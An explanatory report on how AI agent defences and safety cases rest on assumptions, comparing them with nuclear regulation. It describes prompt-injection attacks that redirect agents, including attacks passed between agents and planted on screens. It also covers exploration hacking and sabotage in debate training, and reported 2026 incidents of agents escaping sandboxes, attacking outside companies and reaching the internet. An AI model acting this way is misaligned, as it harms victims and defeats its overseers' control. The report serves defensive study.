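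CaMeL checks each action just before the agent takes it. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) adds a check of the whole program before it starts. It translates the program into a diagram of all the paths the program could take and tests every path against rules such as "no payment without an earlier approval" or "every opened ticket eventually gets closed". If a path breaks a rule, the privileged model gets a description of the problem and tries to repair the program. The diagram allows loops to repeat any number of times, so the check may reject some safe programs.

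### How much work still gets done

Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a set of office, banking, messaging and travel tasks with planted attacks. In the revised version of their paper, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for an agent without the defence.

Peters-Gill and colleagues measured larger losses when they gave teams of agents a set of industrial maintenance tasks. Running each agent under CaMeL lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, even though the researchers had set no security policies. Most failures occurred because the privileged model must write its program before it sees any data. An ordinary agent that opens a file and finds it needs another can fetch it, but under CaMeL the program must already provide for that step.

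The policies can reduce task completion further. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, ran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks with GPT-5.2. It completed 66.7% of attempts with the policy checks off and 37.5% with them on. The test used only 16 different tasks, and the confidence intervals overlap. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a competing system, reports that an adapted version of CaMeL completed 29 of AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for SecureClaw. In that test, none of the 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded.

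These studies used different models, tasks and adaptations of the software, so they don't show that the original figures were wrong. But a company that wants to use CaMeL should measure the loss on its own tasks before assuming it will be only seven points.

The gain in security is more consistent. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that attacks on their teams of agents succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% with it. Garby and colleagues attribute much of this protection to the separation of the two models. In about two-thirds of the banking tests, the attack requires an action that would never appear in a program written for the user's task, so the separation is generally enough to stop it. The policies matter in the remaining third, where the attacker wants a payment and the user has also asked for one.

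### What CaMeL still trusts

A defence that treats every invoice as potentially malicious still makes no-failure assumptions about other inputs. According to Nikolaou and colleagues, CaMeL trusts the user's request, the system's standing instructions and the output of some tools. If the finance manager pastes a supplier's email into her request, the privileged model treats the email as part of her instructions.

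CaMeL also depends on its policies, which Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge users have to write and maintain. This makes Willison nervous because he has trouble with such rules even after two decades in application security.

The interpreter is another trusted part, and its tracking has gaps. Garby and colleagues found that a value could stay labeled "public" even though it revealed secret information, and that untrusted text could lose its label when the program inserted it into a longer text. The code that lets CaMeL rerun a program after an error is outside the interpreter, where nothing tracks what the errors reveal. Most of the bugs that Fonseca and colleagues found were at a similar boundary. Garby and colleagues respond with a small programming language and a machine-checked proof that its tracking is correct.

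The protection can also fail between agents. Suppose one agent reads invoices and passes a summary to a second agent, which makes the payments, and both run under CaMeL. The first agent treats the invoice as untrusted, but the second treats the first as its user, so it trusts the summary, including any of the attacker's text that survived in it. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this *boundary laundering*, and it accounts for every attack that succeeded against CaMeL in their tests. They prove that, under mild conditions, no team of agents that handles untrusted data can avoid the problem by protecting each agent separately. They propose sending instructions and data between agents through separate channels, which reduced successful attacks from 0.2% to none but lowered task success on the maintenance tasks by a further 3.2 points on average.

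Agents that work by looking at a screen and clicking are harder to protect in this way. The program can include several possible next steps, and the agent takes one depending on what appears on the screen. An attacker who controls part of the screen can therefore push the agent towards a step meant for another situation. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) tests extra checks against such attacks. Altered images got past even the strictest check, which also raised many false alarms.

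CaMeL protects less well against the other two kinds of compromise. It offers no protection against a thief who has the weights, because he can run the model without it. If poisoned data has altered the privileged model, that model might write a harmful program in response to an honest request, and only the policies could block it.

### Whether to assume the worst everywhere

One objection is that a system that trusts nothing can do nothing. CaMeL's results with its policies on partly support this, and some of the loss of usefulness is unavoidable. For example, an invoice is a document from an outsider that tells a company whom to pay and how much, so an agent can't pay invoices if no outside document may influence a payment. Garby and colleagues quote the developers of a similar system, who observed that many AgentDojo tasks "involve flows that no secure policy would admit".

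One reply is that the restrictions are worth the tasks they make the agent fail. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, praises a paper by eleven researchers at IBM, Google, Microsoft and elsewhere, who recommend deliberately building agents that can't carry out arbitrary tasks. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much harm a failed task does compared with a successful attack. Suppose a defence makes the agent fail at 7 more tasks in 100 and prevents an attack that would otherwise succeed once in 1,000 tasks. The defence is worthwhile if a successful attack does more harm than 70 failed tasks. If the agent pays invoices, a failed task means that a clerk spends a few minutes making the payment herself, so preventing one $50,000 theft easily justifies the defence. An agent that only sorts incoming mail into folders may not need it.

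A designer can also relax the rule where the task requires it. Garby and colleagues let the privileged model mark certain untrusted data as acceptable when it writes the program, before it could have seen anything from an attacker. Their agent completed 75% of the banking attempts with GPT-5.2, and across three models only 2 of 1,296 attacks succeeded. In both, the user had asked the agent to follow the payment instructions in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file. Tracking where data came from can't detect a false bill. With the relaxation removed, the agent blocked this attack, but the completion rate on ordinary tasks fell by 10 to 13 percentage points for the two models tested that way.

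Tallam and Miller (2025) suggest in *Operationalizing CaMeL* that checks should be stricter where the potential harm is greater. Reading a calendar would need only a basic check, moving a file would need a quick confirmation if it involved untrusted data, and a bank transfer would need full checks and approval. They did not test the scheme on CaMeL, but it applies the worst-case assumption where mistakes are hardest to reverse.

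Asking people to approve exceptions brings back the problem of tired approvers, and Debenedetti and colleagues list user fatigue among CaMeL's limitations. The invoice company would do better to keep exceptions rare. It could let the agent pay existing suppliers at the accounts on file, and hold every new supplier or change of account until someone phones the supplier on a number the company already had or found for itself.

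## How safety cases for AI state their assumptions, and which ones failed in 2026

After the invoice company has capped the agent's payments and arranged to confirm every new account by phone, it still relies on several assumptions, including that the bank will enforce the cap and that the records its staff take the phone numbers from can be trusted. Somebody has to write these assumptions down, give reasons to believe them and decide whether the company can go ahead. Engineers in nuclear power, aviation and other dangerous industries do this in a structured argument called a safety case. Feakins, Habli and Morgan trace the formal introduction of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965 in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026).

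AI developers have recently taken up the idea. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that one of its agents had done something the company's safety case assumed was impossible.

### Claims, evidence and reasons for doubt

A safety case begins with a *claim* about the whole system. The developer divides it into smaller claims until each is narrow enough to support with *evidence*, such as a proof, a test result or a maintenance record. An *argument* is the reasoning that leads from evidence to a claim, or from several smaller claims to a larger one. An *assumption* is something the developer relies on without giving evidence. A *defeater* is a reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or the inference that connects them.

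Part of a safety case for the invoice agent might look like this:

- *Claim 1:* From January to June, the company sends no money to an account that is not on its approved list.
- *Argument:* Every payment order goes through the guard program, and the guard stops any order for an unlisted account.
- *Claim 1.1:* The guard stops every order for an unlisted account. *Evidence:* a machine-checked proof of its fifty lines of code.
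- *Claim 1.2:* Every payment order goes through the guard. *Evidence:* staff sent the bank 40 orders by other routes, and the bank refused them all.
- *Assumption A:* Only the finance manager can change the approved list.

A reviewer then looks for defeaters. She might find that the staff sent their 40 orders to the bank's test system, which has different settings from the live one. This casts doubt on the evidence for Claim 1.2. She might also notice that someone could alter an order after the guard has checked it. Claim 1 could then be false even if Claims 1.1 and 1.2 are both true, so the flaw is in the argument. Or she might find a payment to an unlisted account on February's bank statement, which would show that Claim 1 is false but not why.

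The company can answer some defeaters. It can repeat the 40 orders on the live system, and it can have the guard sign each order so that the bank rejects any that someone has changed. It has no answer to the February payment and should stop the agent until it finds the cause. If it accepts a defeater, it should leave it in the document so that whoever approves the deployment sees it.

Developers sometimes leave out the argument that connects a claim to its evidence. Feakins and colleagues criticise a published template in which a claim that an AI system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack rests directly on evidence. The invoice company would make the same mistake if it wrote "the agent misreads at most 1 invoice in 1,000" and cited only 3,000 trials without an error. It would also need to explain why those trials represent the agent's real work, so that readers could dispute its reasoning.

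### Turning an assumption into a claim

Assumption A matters as much as the proof, because the guard can't be more reliable than the list. The reviewer can therefore insist that the company turn the assumption into a claim and support it with evidence. The evidence might be the list's permission settings and a test in which someone logged in as the agent tried and failed to add an account. The new claim requires a new assumption, that nobody changes those settings before June. The company can log every change, but then it has to assume that somebody reads the log.

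This could go on forever, so the company has to decide where to stop. It should almost always test an assumption that is easy to test and would be disastrous if it failed. For each assumption that remains, the company can put one person in charge and choose an event that would show it to be false. For example, it might hold all payments whenever the list's permissions change, until the finance manager confirms the change.

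Small doubts about assumptions add up. If a safety case rests on five assumptions and each is 98% likely to hold, the chance that at least one fails is at most 10%. That chance is lower if the assumptions tend to fail together, and can be as low as 2%. Shared causes of failure make a layered defence less reliable, however, because it needs only one safeguard to work, while a safety case needs all of its assumptions to be true.

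### Allowing for errors instead of assuming there are none

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, show how a developer might avoid assuming that a very capable agent always behaves well. They allow the agent a small error rate and argue that the errors would do tolerable harm. They call this a sketch because it outlines an argument a developer might one day make, and much of it relies on unfinished research.

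In the sketch, an AI company uses a slightly superhuman agent for AI research, on tasks that would take a person 5 to 15 days. The agent might sabotage the research, for example by reporting false results, and its supervisors may not be able to tell good work from bad. The company therefore trains it through debate, rewarding two AI systems according to how a person judges their arguments. In Buhl and colleagues' version, one system, Alice, breaks its answer into smaller claims, and the other, Bob, estimates how likely each one is to be true. The rules should make both systems honest at equilibrium, when each plays as well as it can against the other.

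The developer has to defend four claims:

1. Training has brought the systems close to an equilibrium of the debate game.
2. Close to equilibrium, the agent makes mistakes in at most a small fraction ε′ of cases.
3. While the agent is in use, continued training keeps its error rate from rising above ε.
4. An agent with an error rate of ε cannot cause unacceptable harm.

A limit on how often the agent errs does not limit which errors it makes. Suppose ε is 1% and the agent answers 100 questions. Its one false answer might be about how best to cache some data, or about whether the company's next model is safe to use. An agent with bad intentions would choose to answer the safety question falsely. To defend the fourth claim, the developer therefore has to treat each error as the worst one possible.

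Buhl and colleagues do this with a definition from the AI researcher Paul Christiano. Let ρ be the most that any single decision can cost, and k the number of decisions the agent makes before retraining can correct it. A setting is *low-stakes* if ρ × k is small compared with everything that the company could lose. If the training objective is perfect, an agent that keeps training while it works can stay close to a fully aligned one. Over T decisions, the total shortfall grows no faster than

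ρ × k × √T

Suppose the invoice agent can pay at most $500 at a time and the company retrains it after every ten payments, so ρ × k is $5,000. Leaving aside an unspecified constant factor, the formula gives a total loss of $500,000 over 10,000 payments, or $50 a payment, and $5 million over a million payments, or $5 a payment. The average loss falls as the agent makes more payments, but the total keeps growing. The formula is no help if a single decision could ruin the company, because ρ would then be the value of the whole company.

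Buhl and colleagues try to limit the damage that any decision could do. The company runs two copies of the agent. One discusses research with the staff but cannot run code, and the company logs and monitors those conversations. The other runs experiments in an offline datacentre for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and sends back something like a research paper. The company then resets the datacentre, which limits how many steps of a longer plan the agent can carry out. The staff ask only conceptual and empirical questions about AI research, on which Buhl and colleagues expect human judges to be less biased than on questions of value.

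### What the debate argument still assumes

Claim 1 fails if the model avoids trying certain strategies in training so that training cannot reinforce them, which researchers call *exploration hacking*. For example, a debater might never use a strong counterargument, to keep people from learning about it. The developer needs evidence that the models are not giving up large rewards in this way, and Buhl and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how to get it. One of their ideas is to train Bob further while keeping Alice fixed. If Alice's reward barely falls, that is some evidence that Alice was not holding back, provided Bob makes a real effort in the extra training.

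Claim 2 fails if a debater can win with an argument whose flaw neither system could find with any realistic amount of computing. The new debate rules should make such arguments a losing strategy, but they assume that the result is not sensitive to small changes in the probabilities. If that assumption is false for some question, the procedure returns no answer. The company loses some usefulness but does not receive a false result, so this assumption is much safer to be wrong about than most of the others.

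The human judges also have to reward correct answers reliably enough. In experiments, debate has made judges more accurate when the debaters had information that the judges lacked. Buhl and colleagues report that experiments have so far not shown the same improvement when debaters and judges had similar information. This matters because a superhuman agent might differ from its judges mainly in ability rather than information.

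Claim 4 assumes that the agent is not extremely superhuman and that the offline datacentre really is offline. Whether the datacentre is isolated is an ordinary computer security question, which a proof about honest debate doesn't address. Isolation matters even more during training, because the limit on errors applies only once the systems are close to equilibrium, and until then the company may have little other protection.

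Buhl and colleagues don't think anyone can currently make a strong safety argument from their sketch. They suggest combining it with independent arguments, such as tests of the agent's behaviour or studies of its internal workings, so that the overall case can be decent even if each argument has flaws. A developer who did this would have to show that the arguments don't share a flaw, as an engineer must for safeguards.

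### Objections from safety engineers

Feakins and colleagues, who study safety at the University of York, think that AI researchers use the term "safety case" but not enough of the method. They mainly object that most of this work concerns a single decision, whether to release a finished model. The developer tests the model, finds no serious problem and argues that it is therefore safe. In aerospace, they point out, an engine is safe because engineers made decisions throughout its development to reduce the danger, and testing is only one of many steps. A traditional safety case runs from the start of design until the system goes out of service.

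They also dislike having a separate safety case for each stage, such as pretraining, because choices made at one stage affect the others. They disagree with a suggestion that a developer's safety culture matters mainly for less capable systems, and argue that it may matter more for powerful systems whose workings nobody understands. They warn of "paper safety", in which a company writes a document to confirm a decision it has already made.

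Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, similarly believes that safety cases make people reason worse, and would prefer developers to concentrate on collecting evidence. Someone whose job is to argue that a product is safe may well stop looking for signs that it isn't. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way to gather evidence about risk throughout development. Requiring every case to list its unanswered defeaters would also help, especially if the people looking for them don't work for the team that wants to launch.

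The criticism about timing is fairer to some papers than to others. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), one of the papers that started this line of work, asks developers to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy, and counts training as part of development. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that some of the papers discuss the whole life of a system, though only briefly. They also argue that if AI researchers adopt none of the practices of other industries, they can't cite those industries' success as a reason to write safety cases. They are right, but a written list of assumptions can still help people decide what to test and, after an accident, where to look. Feakins and colleagues would keep both safety cases and the tests that AI researchers have developed.

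### July 2026

OpenAI tests unreleased models in *sandboxes*, digital environments that should have no connection to the internet. In July 2026, agents escaped their sandboxes and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reports that hundreds of agents took part.

The safety of these tests depended on the isolation holding and, if it failed, on OpenAI's monitoring revealing the problem quickly. OpenAI's technical report on the incident, published in August, dates the attack to July 11–13. Hugging Face, the victim, disclosed it on July 16, but OpenAI did not find that its own agents were probably responsible until July 20. This delay suggests that OpenAI's monitoring did not cover everything it needed to.

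In August, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning, training that rewards a model for good results, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. During the pause it strengthened its research environments, tried to break out of them and extended monitoring to more of them. It kept its largest planned training run on hold while it checked its safeguards on smaller ones. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* gives another reason for these steps: early evidence that a coming model might reach the cyber capability level that OpenAI classes as critical.

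A different assumption failed inside OpenAI at about the same time. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company let some employees use a model trained to work on a task for a long time. The model failed in ways that the tests before deployment had not captured, so OpenAI withdrew it, built new tests from those failures and later restored limited access. The old tests may have been accurate for short tasks, but OpenAI explains that a model that keeps trying for longer has more opportunities to do something unwanted.

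Anthropic also had trouble isolating its evaluations. On July 30, Anadolu Agency reported, it disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during evaluations it had misconfigured, some as early as April. Such cybersecurity tests are safe only if the systems under attack belong to the test. In an August 31 post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. A pause prevents harm while it lasts, but the company still has to show afterwards that its settings are correct.

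### September 2026

On September 20, an agent that OpenAI was training on a search task reached an outside chatbot, although it should have had no access to the live internet. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sandbox failure allows AI agent to gain internet access*, the agent sent at least 20 queries, including one for the capital of France. OpenAI called this much less severe than some of its earlier incidents.

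OpenAI published a report within five days. As quoted in Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), the company said its safety case had depended on the assumptions that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded.

The assumption about access was false. The one about detection seems to have held, because the monitoring system raised an alert and a human reviewer acknowledged it within three minutes. But OpenAI had expected the run to stop automatically, which it did not, and nobody stopped it by hand until about two and a half hours later. Detection is useful only if it leads to a response, and OpenAI's summary of its safety case mentions detecting a breakout but not stopping one.

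The failure of the automatic stop also seems to have weakened the human backup. Business Standard reports that the failure led to confusion about whether the run should have stopped. Staff who expect dangerous runs to stop automatically may assume nothing serious is wrong when a run continues.

OpenAI decided not to resume training this model, even though the training already penalised the behaviour correctly. A correct penalty can make a behaviour rarer over time, but it doesn't prevent it while the model is still learning. Buhl and colleagues' argument includes no error bound for this learning period.

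The incident is evidence both for and against writing safety cases this early. OpenAI had a safety case, and it did not prevent the breakout. The company had done some testing of its assumption about access by spending part of the summer trying to break out of its own environments, but those attempts missed the gap that the agent found, which is a familiar limit of fault injection. But the company could say quickly and publicly which premise had been wrong, and outsiders can compare that premise with whatever replaces it, so it is easier to hold the company to its assumption than if it had never written it down.

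Kahn reports that OpenAI had acknowledged dozens of other incidents since July, some affecting government websites in the US and Australia. Kahn also reports that the research firm Transluce had found signs of an attempted attack on a cryptocurrency exchange on September 19 and 20. OpenAI had not replied to questions about Transluce's finding.

### What OpenAI now requires

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. It calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. Its guidelines are early, and OpenAI is still working to codify them. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that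 they cover only this kind of training and not the use of a finished model, inside or outside the company. This omission is nearly the reverse of the one Feakins and colleagues criticized.

The guidelines recommend removing flawed tasks from the training data, penalising models that exploit loopholes, tracking how often a model recognises a test, and stopping training if that rate passes a set limit. They also recommend trying to break through every barrier and service that a model could reach, and keeping records that nobody can alter.

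OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026, describes a wider set of rules. A model now has to pass one safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before public release. OpenAI says it has introduced safety cases, requires stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training, and has held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, to meet its standards. An internal advisory group and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board "may" take part in reviewing and overseeing these decisions, but the wording does not require them to.

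The table compares the failed assumptions with the measures OpenAI has since adopted or recommended. The last column lists what a reviewer would still have to ask about.

| Assumption that failed | What OpenAI has done or recommended | What still has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Agents in a sandbox cannot reach the internet | Frontier training without live internet access, behind several barriers that OpenAI keeps attacking with its own strongest models | Those models find the gaps before an agent in training does |
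| Monitoring covers the places where agents can do harm | Monitoring in most settings where models are in use, and in all internal ones that give a model tools | The settings without monitoring really are less dangerous |
| The network restrictions have no gap | Two more blocking controls, either of which would have stopped the September agent | A new route past one control does not also get past the other |
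| An alert stops the run | A guideline that an urgent alert should call a person and pause the run automatically | Somebody regularly tests the pause on a live run |
| Tests before deployment reveal how a model fails | New tests built from failures seen in use | Future failures resemble past ones |

The agent in September should already have been offline, so the rule against internet access mainly changes how OpenAI enforces the isolation and how widely it applies. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that training restarted on October 1 and that agents now work with a stored copy of web pages. OpenAI says it might allow wider access once its safeguards improve enough, but it has not said what would count as enough, so a future decision to reconnect the models would be hard for an outsider to check.

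### Are the layers independent?

OpenAI presents its protections as four layers. It relies more on sandboxing and monitoring during training, and more on the model's good behaviour and system-level controls once people use the model. OpenAI writes that if one layer fails, the others help to prevent harm, limit the consequences or alert staff. To show that the layers will do this, it would need to argue that whatever defeats one layer tends to leave the others working.

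Under the September guidelines, automated graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning. A model rewarded for how its reasoning looked could learn to hide its intentions, so training meant to improve its behaviour could damage the monitoring. This rule removes one way for the two layers to fail together. Unalterable records also prevent an agent from tampering with a later investigation into its actions.

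A sudden rise in capability could weaken sandboxing and monitoring at once, and these are the two layers OpenAI relies on most during training. OpenAI acknowledges that some models are easier to monitor than others, and InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI has found monitoring gets harder as models become more capable. A more capable agent is presumably also better at finding gaps in a sandbox.

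OpenAI says that the two blocking controls added after September are independent and that either would have prevented the access. That shows that each is sufficient against a route the company already knows about, but not whether they would fail independently against an unknown one.

The incidents offer some evidence about whether the layers fail together. In July, isolation failed and monitoring apparently missed it for days. In September, isolation failed again, but monitoring caught it and the automatic stop then failed. Two cases are far too few to estimate how often the layers fail together, but OpenAI has many more. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published on September 16 alongside six reports, commits the company to tracking, investigating and disclosing cases of unwanted behaviour. If OpenAI recorded which layers failed and which held in every incident,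 outsiders could begin to measure how often failures coincide. OpenAI could also switch off one layer at a time in a test environment and count how many of the resulting problems the others catch.

### Other developers and common standards

Buhl and colleagues report that Google DeepMind promised safety cases for future models that cross certain capability thresholds, and that Anthropic and OpenAI promised similar documents. Anthropic's 2025 policy, which it has since rewritten, called for an "affirmative case" that identifies the most immediate risks from models with misaligned goals and explains how the company has reduced them to an acceptable level. These promises apply once a model is capable enough, whereas OpenAI's September guidelines call for documentation before a training run continues.

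Anthropic has also delayed the pretraining of new frontier models by six weeks. InfoCom, citing TechCrunch, reports that the company decided this independently of any security incidents, so the delay was apparently not a response to the misconfigured evaluations.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, propose common standards that would require developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before their models pass each set level of capability. The requirements for the first level would focus on whether people can still monitor the models. OpenAI argues that common standards would keep cautious companies from falling behind. It says that when it paused, it accepted a disadvantage without knowing whether its competitors were doing the same.

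A rule like this assumes that somebody can tell when a model is about to reach the threshold. OpenAI favours combining *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text, with other evaluations. It has published its models' progress on perplexity, but the figures come from internal code and nobody outside the company can verify them. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that the values are hard to compare between companies and miss improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become much more dangerous with little change in its perplexity, and unless the other evaluations detected the change, nobody would ask its developer for a safety case.

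## How regulators plan for failures outside the design

A safety case covers only the failures that its writers foresaw. Regulators also have to decide what companies must do about the rest. Nuclear regulators have worked on this problem for decades, with some good ideas and some expensive mistakes.

### The list of accidents

In nuclear regulation, the *design basis* is the set of accidents and conditions that engineers must build a plant to withstand. *The Near-Term Task Force Review of Insights from the Fukushima Dai-ichi Accident* (Miller, Cubbage and colleagues, 2011), written for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), traces the idea to the early 1960s, when US regulators began to require safety systems for a fixed list of events.

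Regulators also need to set a severity for each event on the list. Legal Planet's *Going Beyond the “Design-Basis Event”* (2012) compares this to a building code that requires a building to survive a magnitude 7.0 earthquake. For floods and earthquakes, US rules start from the worst event on record for the site and its surroundings, then add a margin because the records are short and inexact.

When planning the electricity supply, the designer assumes that the plant loses its connection to the grid and that one part of the emergency supply also fails. A plant with two emergency generators must therefore be designed to survive losing the grid and either generator, but need not be designed to survive losing the grid and both generators.

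With a fixed list, the designer knows when she has finished and the inspector has something to check. But the list leaves out anything more severe than the chosen values, most combinations of failures, and any other event nobody included.

### Adding the loss of all power

A reactor's fuel keeps producing heat after shutdown, and most of the equipment that removes this heat runs on alternating current. By the 1980s, according to the NRC's *Item A-44*, plants had reported many cases of emergency diesel generators failing to start or keep running. A few plants had lost grid power and all their generators at once, but they restored power before serious harm occurred.

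In 1988, the NRC responded with a rule on *station blackout*, the loss of all alternating current except what batteries or a separate alternate source can supply. Each plant must keep its fuel cool through a blackout of a specified length. The current text of the rule, eCFR's *Loss of all alternating current power*, bases that length on the number and reliability of the plant's backup sources, how often the site loses the grid, and how long repairs probably take. The longest blackout any plant had to plan for was 16 hours, according to NRC's *Station Blackout Mitigation Strategies* (2013).

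The rule removed the assumption that some generator always works, but it relied on new assumptions. NRC staff thought fires, floods and earthquakes were so unlikely to cut a plant off from the grid that plants could ignore that possibility. They also assumed that a blackout would affect only one reactor at a site. These two assumptions tend to fail together, because a flood that reaches one reactor can easily reach its neighbour. Once the NRC had accepted a plant's figure for how long a blackout would last, the plant did not have to update it, even if its generators became less reliable.

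Miller and colleagues note that the NRC never added station blackout to its list of design-basis events and did not require the blackout equipment to meet its strictest quality rules. The NRC dealt with several other problems the same way over the years, and Miller and colleagues call the result a "patchwork".

### Fukushima

On March 11, 2011, a magnitude 9.0 earthquake cut the grid connection to all six reactors at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. The three reactors that were running shut down automatically, and the emergency generators started. About 40 minutes later, a tsunami flooded the site. Units 1 to 5 lost all AC power. Unit 6 kept one air-cooled generator, which the operators also connected to Unit 5, and this saved both reactors.

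The fuel lost its cooling within hours in Unit 1, after about 36 hours in Unit 3 and after about 70 hours in Unit 2, and it melted in all three. The US blackout rule did not apply in Japan, but an American plant that met the rule could have been just as unprepared for a flood that disabled several reactors for days.

American Nuclear Society's *Fukushima Appendix E* compares the tsunami with what the designers of several plants had assumed.

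| Plant | Tsunami height assumed in the design (m) | Estimated actual height (m) | Ground level (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fukushima Daiichi, Units 1–4 | 5.7 | 14–15 | 10 |
| Fukushima Daiichi, Units 5–6 | 5.7 | 14–15 | 13 |
| Fukushima Daini | 5.2 | 6.5–7 | 12 |
| Onagawa | 13.6 | 13 | 13.8 |

At Onagawa, the assumption held, with 60 centimetres to spare. At Fukushima Daini, the wave was higher than the designers had assumed, but the ground was five metres above the wave. All the running reactors at both plants shut down safely. A false assumption does less damage if the design has a margin that does not depend on it.

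TEPCO, the company that ran Fukushima Daiichi, had also calculated that a much larger tsunami was possible. The IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency, reported in 2015 that TEPCO's trial calculation, based on a 2002 earthquake model, had produced flood levels similar to those of March 2011. TEPCO was still evaluating the question when the tsunami came and had taken no extra precautions.

The plant's designers had missed this danger. Engineers found it when they later recalculated, but there was no rule for what to do while a design assumption was in doubt. The International Business Times quotes the IAEA, which partly blamed "the basic assumption in Japan, reinforced over many decades" that the plants' robust design would protect them. This was a tacit no-failure assumption held by a whole industry and its regulator.

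### Preparing without knowing the cause

In March 2012, the NRC ordered US plants to prepare to lose all alternating-current power and, at the same time, normal access to the water that carries away the reactors' heat. Operators had to assume that this would happen at every reactor on the site and that the power would not come back. They did not have to predict which natural disaster would cause the losses.

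The order divides the response into three phases. First, staff rely on equipment already installed, such as batteries and pumps driven by the reactor's steam. They then bring out portable pumps and generators stored at the site. Finally, they receive enough equipment and supplies from elsewhere to keep going indefinitely.

The main analysis assumes that the batteries work, but the plans also cover their failure. Staff would go to a steam-driven pump, operate it by hand and read the instruments with portable meters. Operators also checked that staff could do the urgent jobs in time. They ran timed drills in simulators and walked through the work in the plant, then compared the results with how long the reactor could go without that work.

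NRC's *Mitigation of Beyond-Design-Basis Events* (2019) made the order a permanent rule. The commissioners approved it three to two, according to Power Magazine's *NRC Greenlights Final Rule Governing Nuclear Plant Mitigation of Severe Events*. The NRC estimated the extra cost at only about $110,000 per site, because the plants had already done most of the work under the order.

The NRC's draft would also have required regular drills, adequate staffing, a clear chain of command and plans that took account of new estimates of flood and earthquake risk, but the NRC removed all of these requirements. Its own rules generally prevent it from imposing a new requirement on existing plants unless the requirement is needed for adequate protection or would bring a substantial safety gain that justifies the cost. The NRC decided that these requirements met neither test. Training is still compulsory,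 but drills appear only in guidance, which calls for one every eight years. One commenter had asked for a drill at least every three years, arguing that skills would decline between drills.

The rule also leaves a gap in the protection of emergency equipment. The current text, eCFR's *Mitigation of beyond-design-basis events*, requires operators to give this equipment reasonable protection from natural events as severe as those in the plant's design basis. A pump meant for a flood worse than the design flood therefore has to survive only the design flood. Some plants may have done more, because the NRC handles the new flood estimates plant by plant in a separate process, but the general rule does not require it.

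Even a generous safety margin can be too small if the estimate it is added to is too low. Miller and colleagues had recommended storing the equipment in watertight enclosures or five to six metres above the design flood level. At Fukushima Daiichi, the second option would have put it at about 11 or 12 metres, still below the height of the tsunami.

### A longer list or a general plan

A regulator who finds that the list of accidents a plant must be designed to withstand was too short can lengthen it, or can require a plan for limiting harm whatever the cause. A longer list gives engineers a definite task, and the defenses they build can work without anyone having to act during the accident, as a sea wall does in a flood. But each addition costs every plant money, and regulators tend to add an event only after it has happened somewhere.

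A general plan can cover accidents that nobody has imagined, because the same pump can cool a reactor after a flood or an earthquake. But it depends on people who may be working in the dark, with equipment that meets a lower standard, and it takes time to carry out. At Fukushima's Unit 1, the water level fell below the top of the fuel within about an hour and a half of the tsunami, so a portable pump would have had to arrive and start very quickly.

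Even a general plan makes assumptions about what has been lost. The NRC's plan assumes that a site has no alternating current and no normal access to cooling water. A list of what could be lost is much shorter than a list of causes and easier to check for gaps, because a reactor needs only a few things to stay safe.

The invoice company could make a similar plan by assuming that it can no longer trust its agent and doesn't know when the problem began. The bank would block the agent's login, staff would pay urgent bills by hand from a saved copy of the supplier list, and someone would check every recent payment by phone. The company could follow the same steps after a software fault, a hidden instruction in an invoice or the theft of a password. These steps cannot recover a transfer that became final within a minute, so the company also needs the approved list and the payment limit.

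### What AI laws require

Rules for AI draw on both approaches but mostly emphasize documents and reports. The EU AI Act comes closest to a traditional engineering standard. Article 15 requires high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults, including faults in their surroundings, and mentions backup plans as one way to achieve this. It also covers deliberate attacks, including poisoned training data and inputs designed to cause mistakes. Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents, which the Act defines to include malfunctions that lead to serious harm.

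Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have separate duties under Article 55 of the Act and can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice. In the United States, California's SB 53 was the first of three similar state laws. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that Illinois' SB 315 closely follows the definitions and thresholds of SB 53 and of New York's amended RAISE Act.

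| Rules | Status | Malfunction | Stolen weights | Loss of control | Deadline for first report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Duties apply from December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system | Systems must resist faults; providers report serious harm | Not named, though systems must resist attacks | Not named, but a person must be able to stop the system | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
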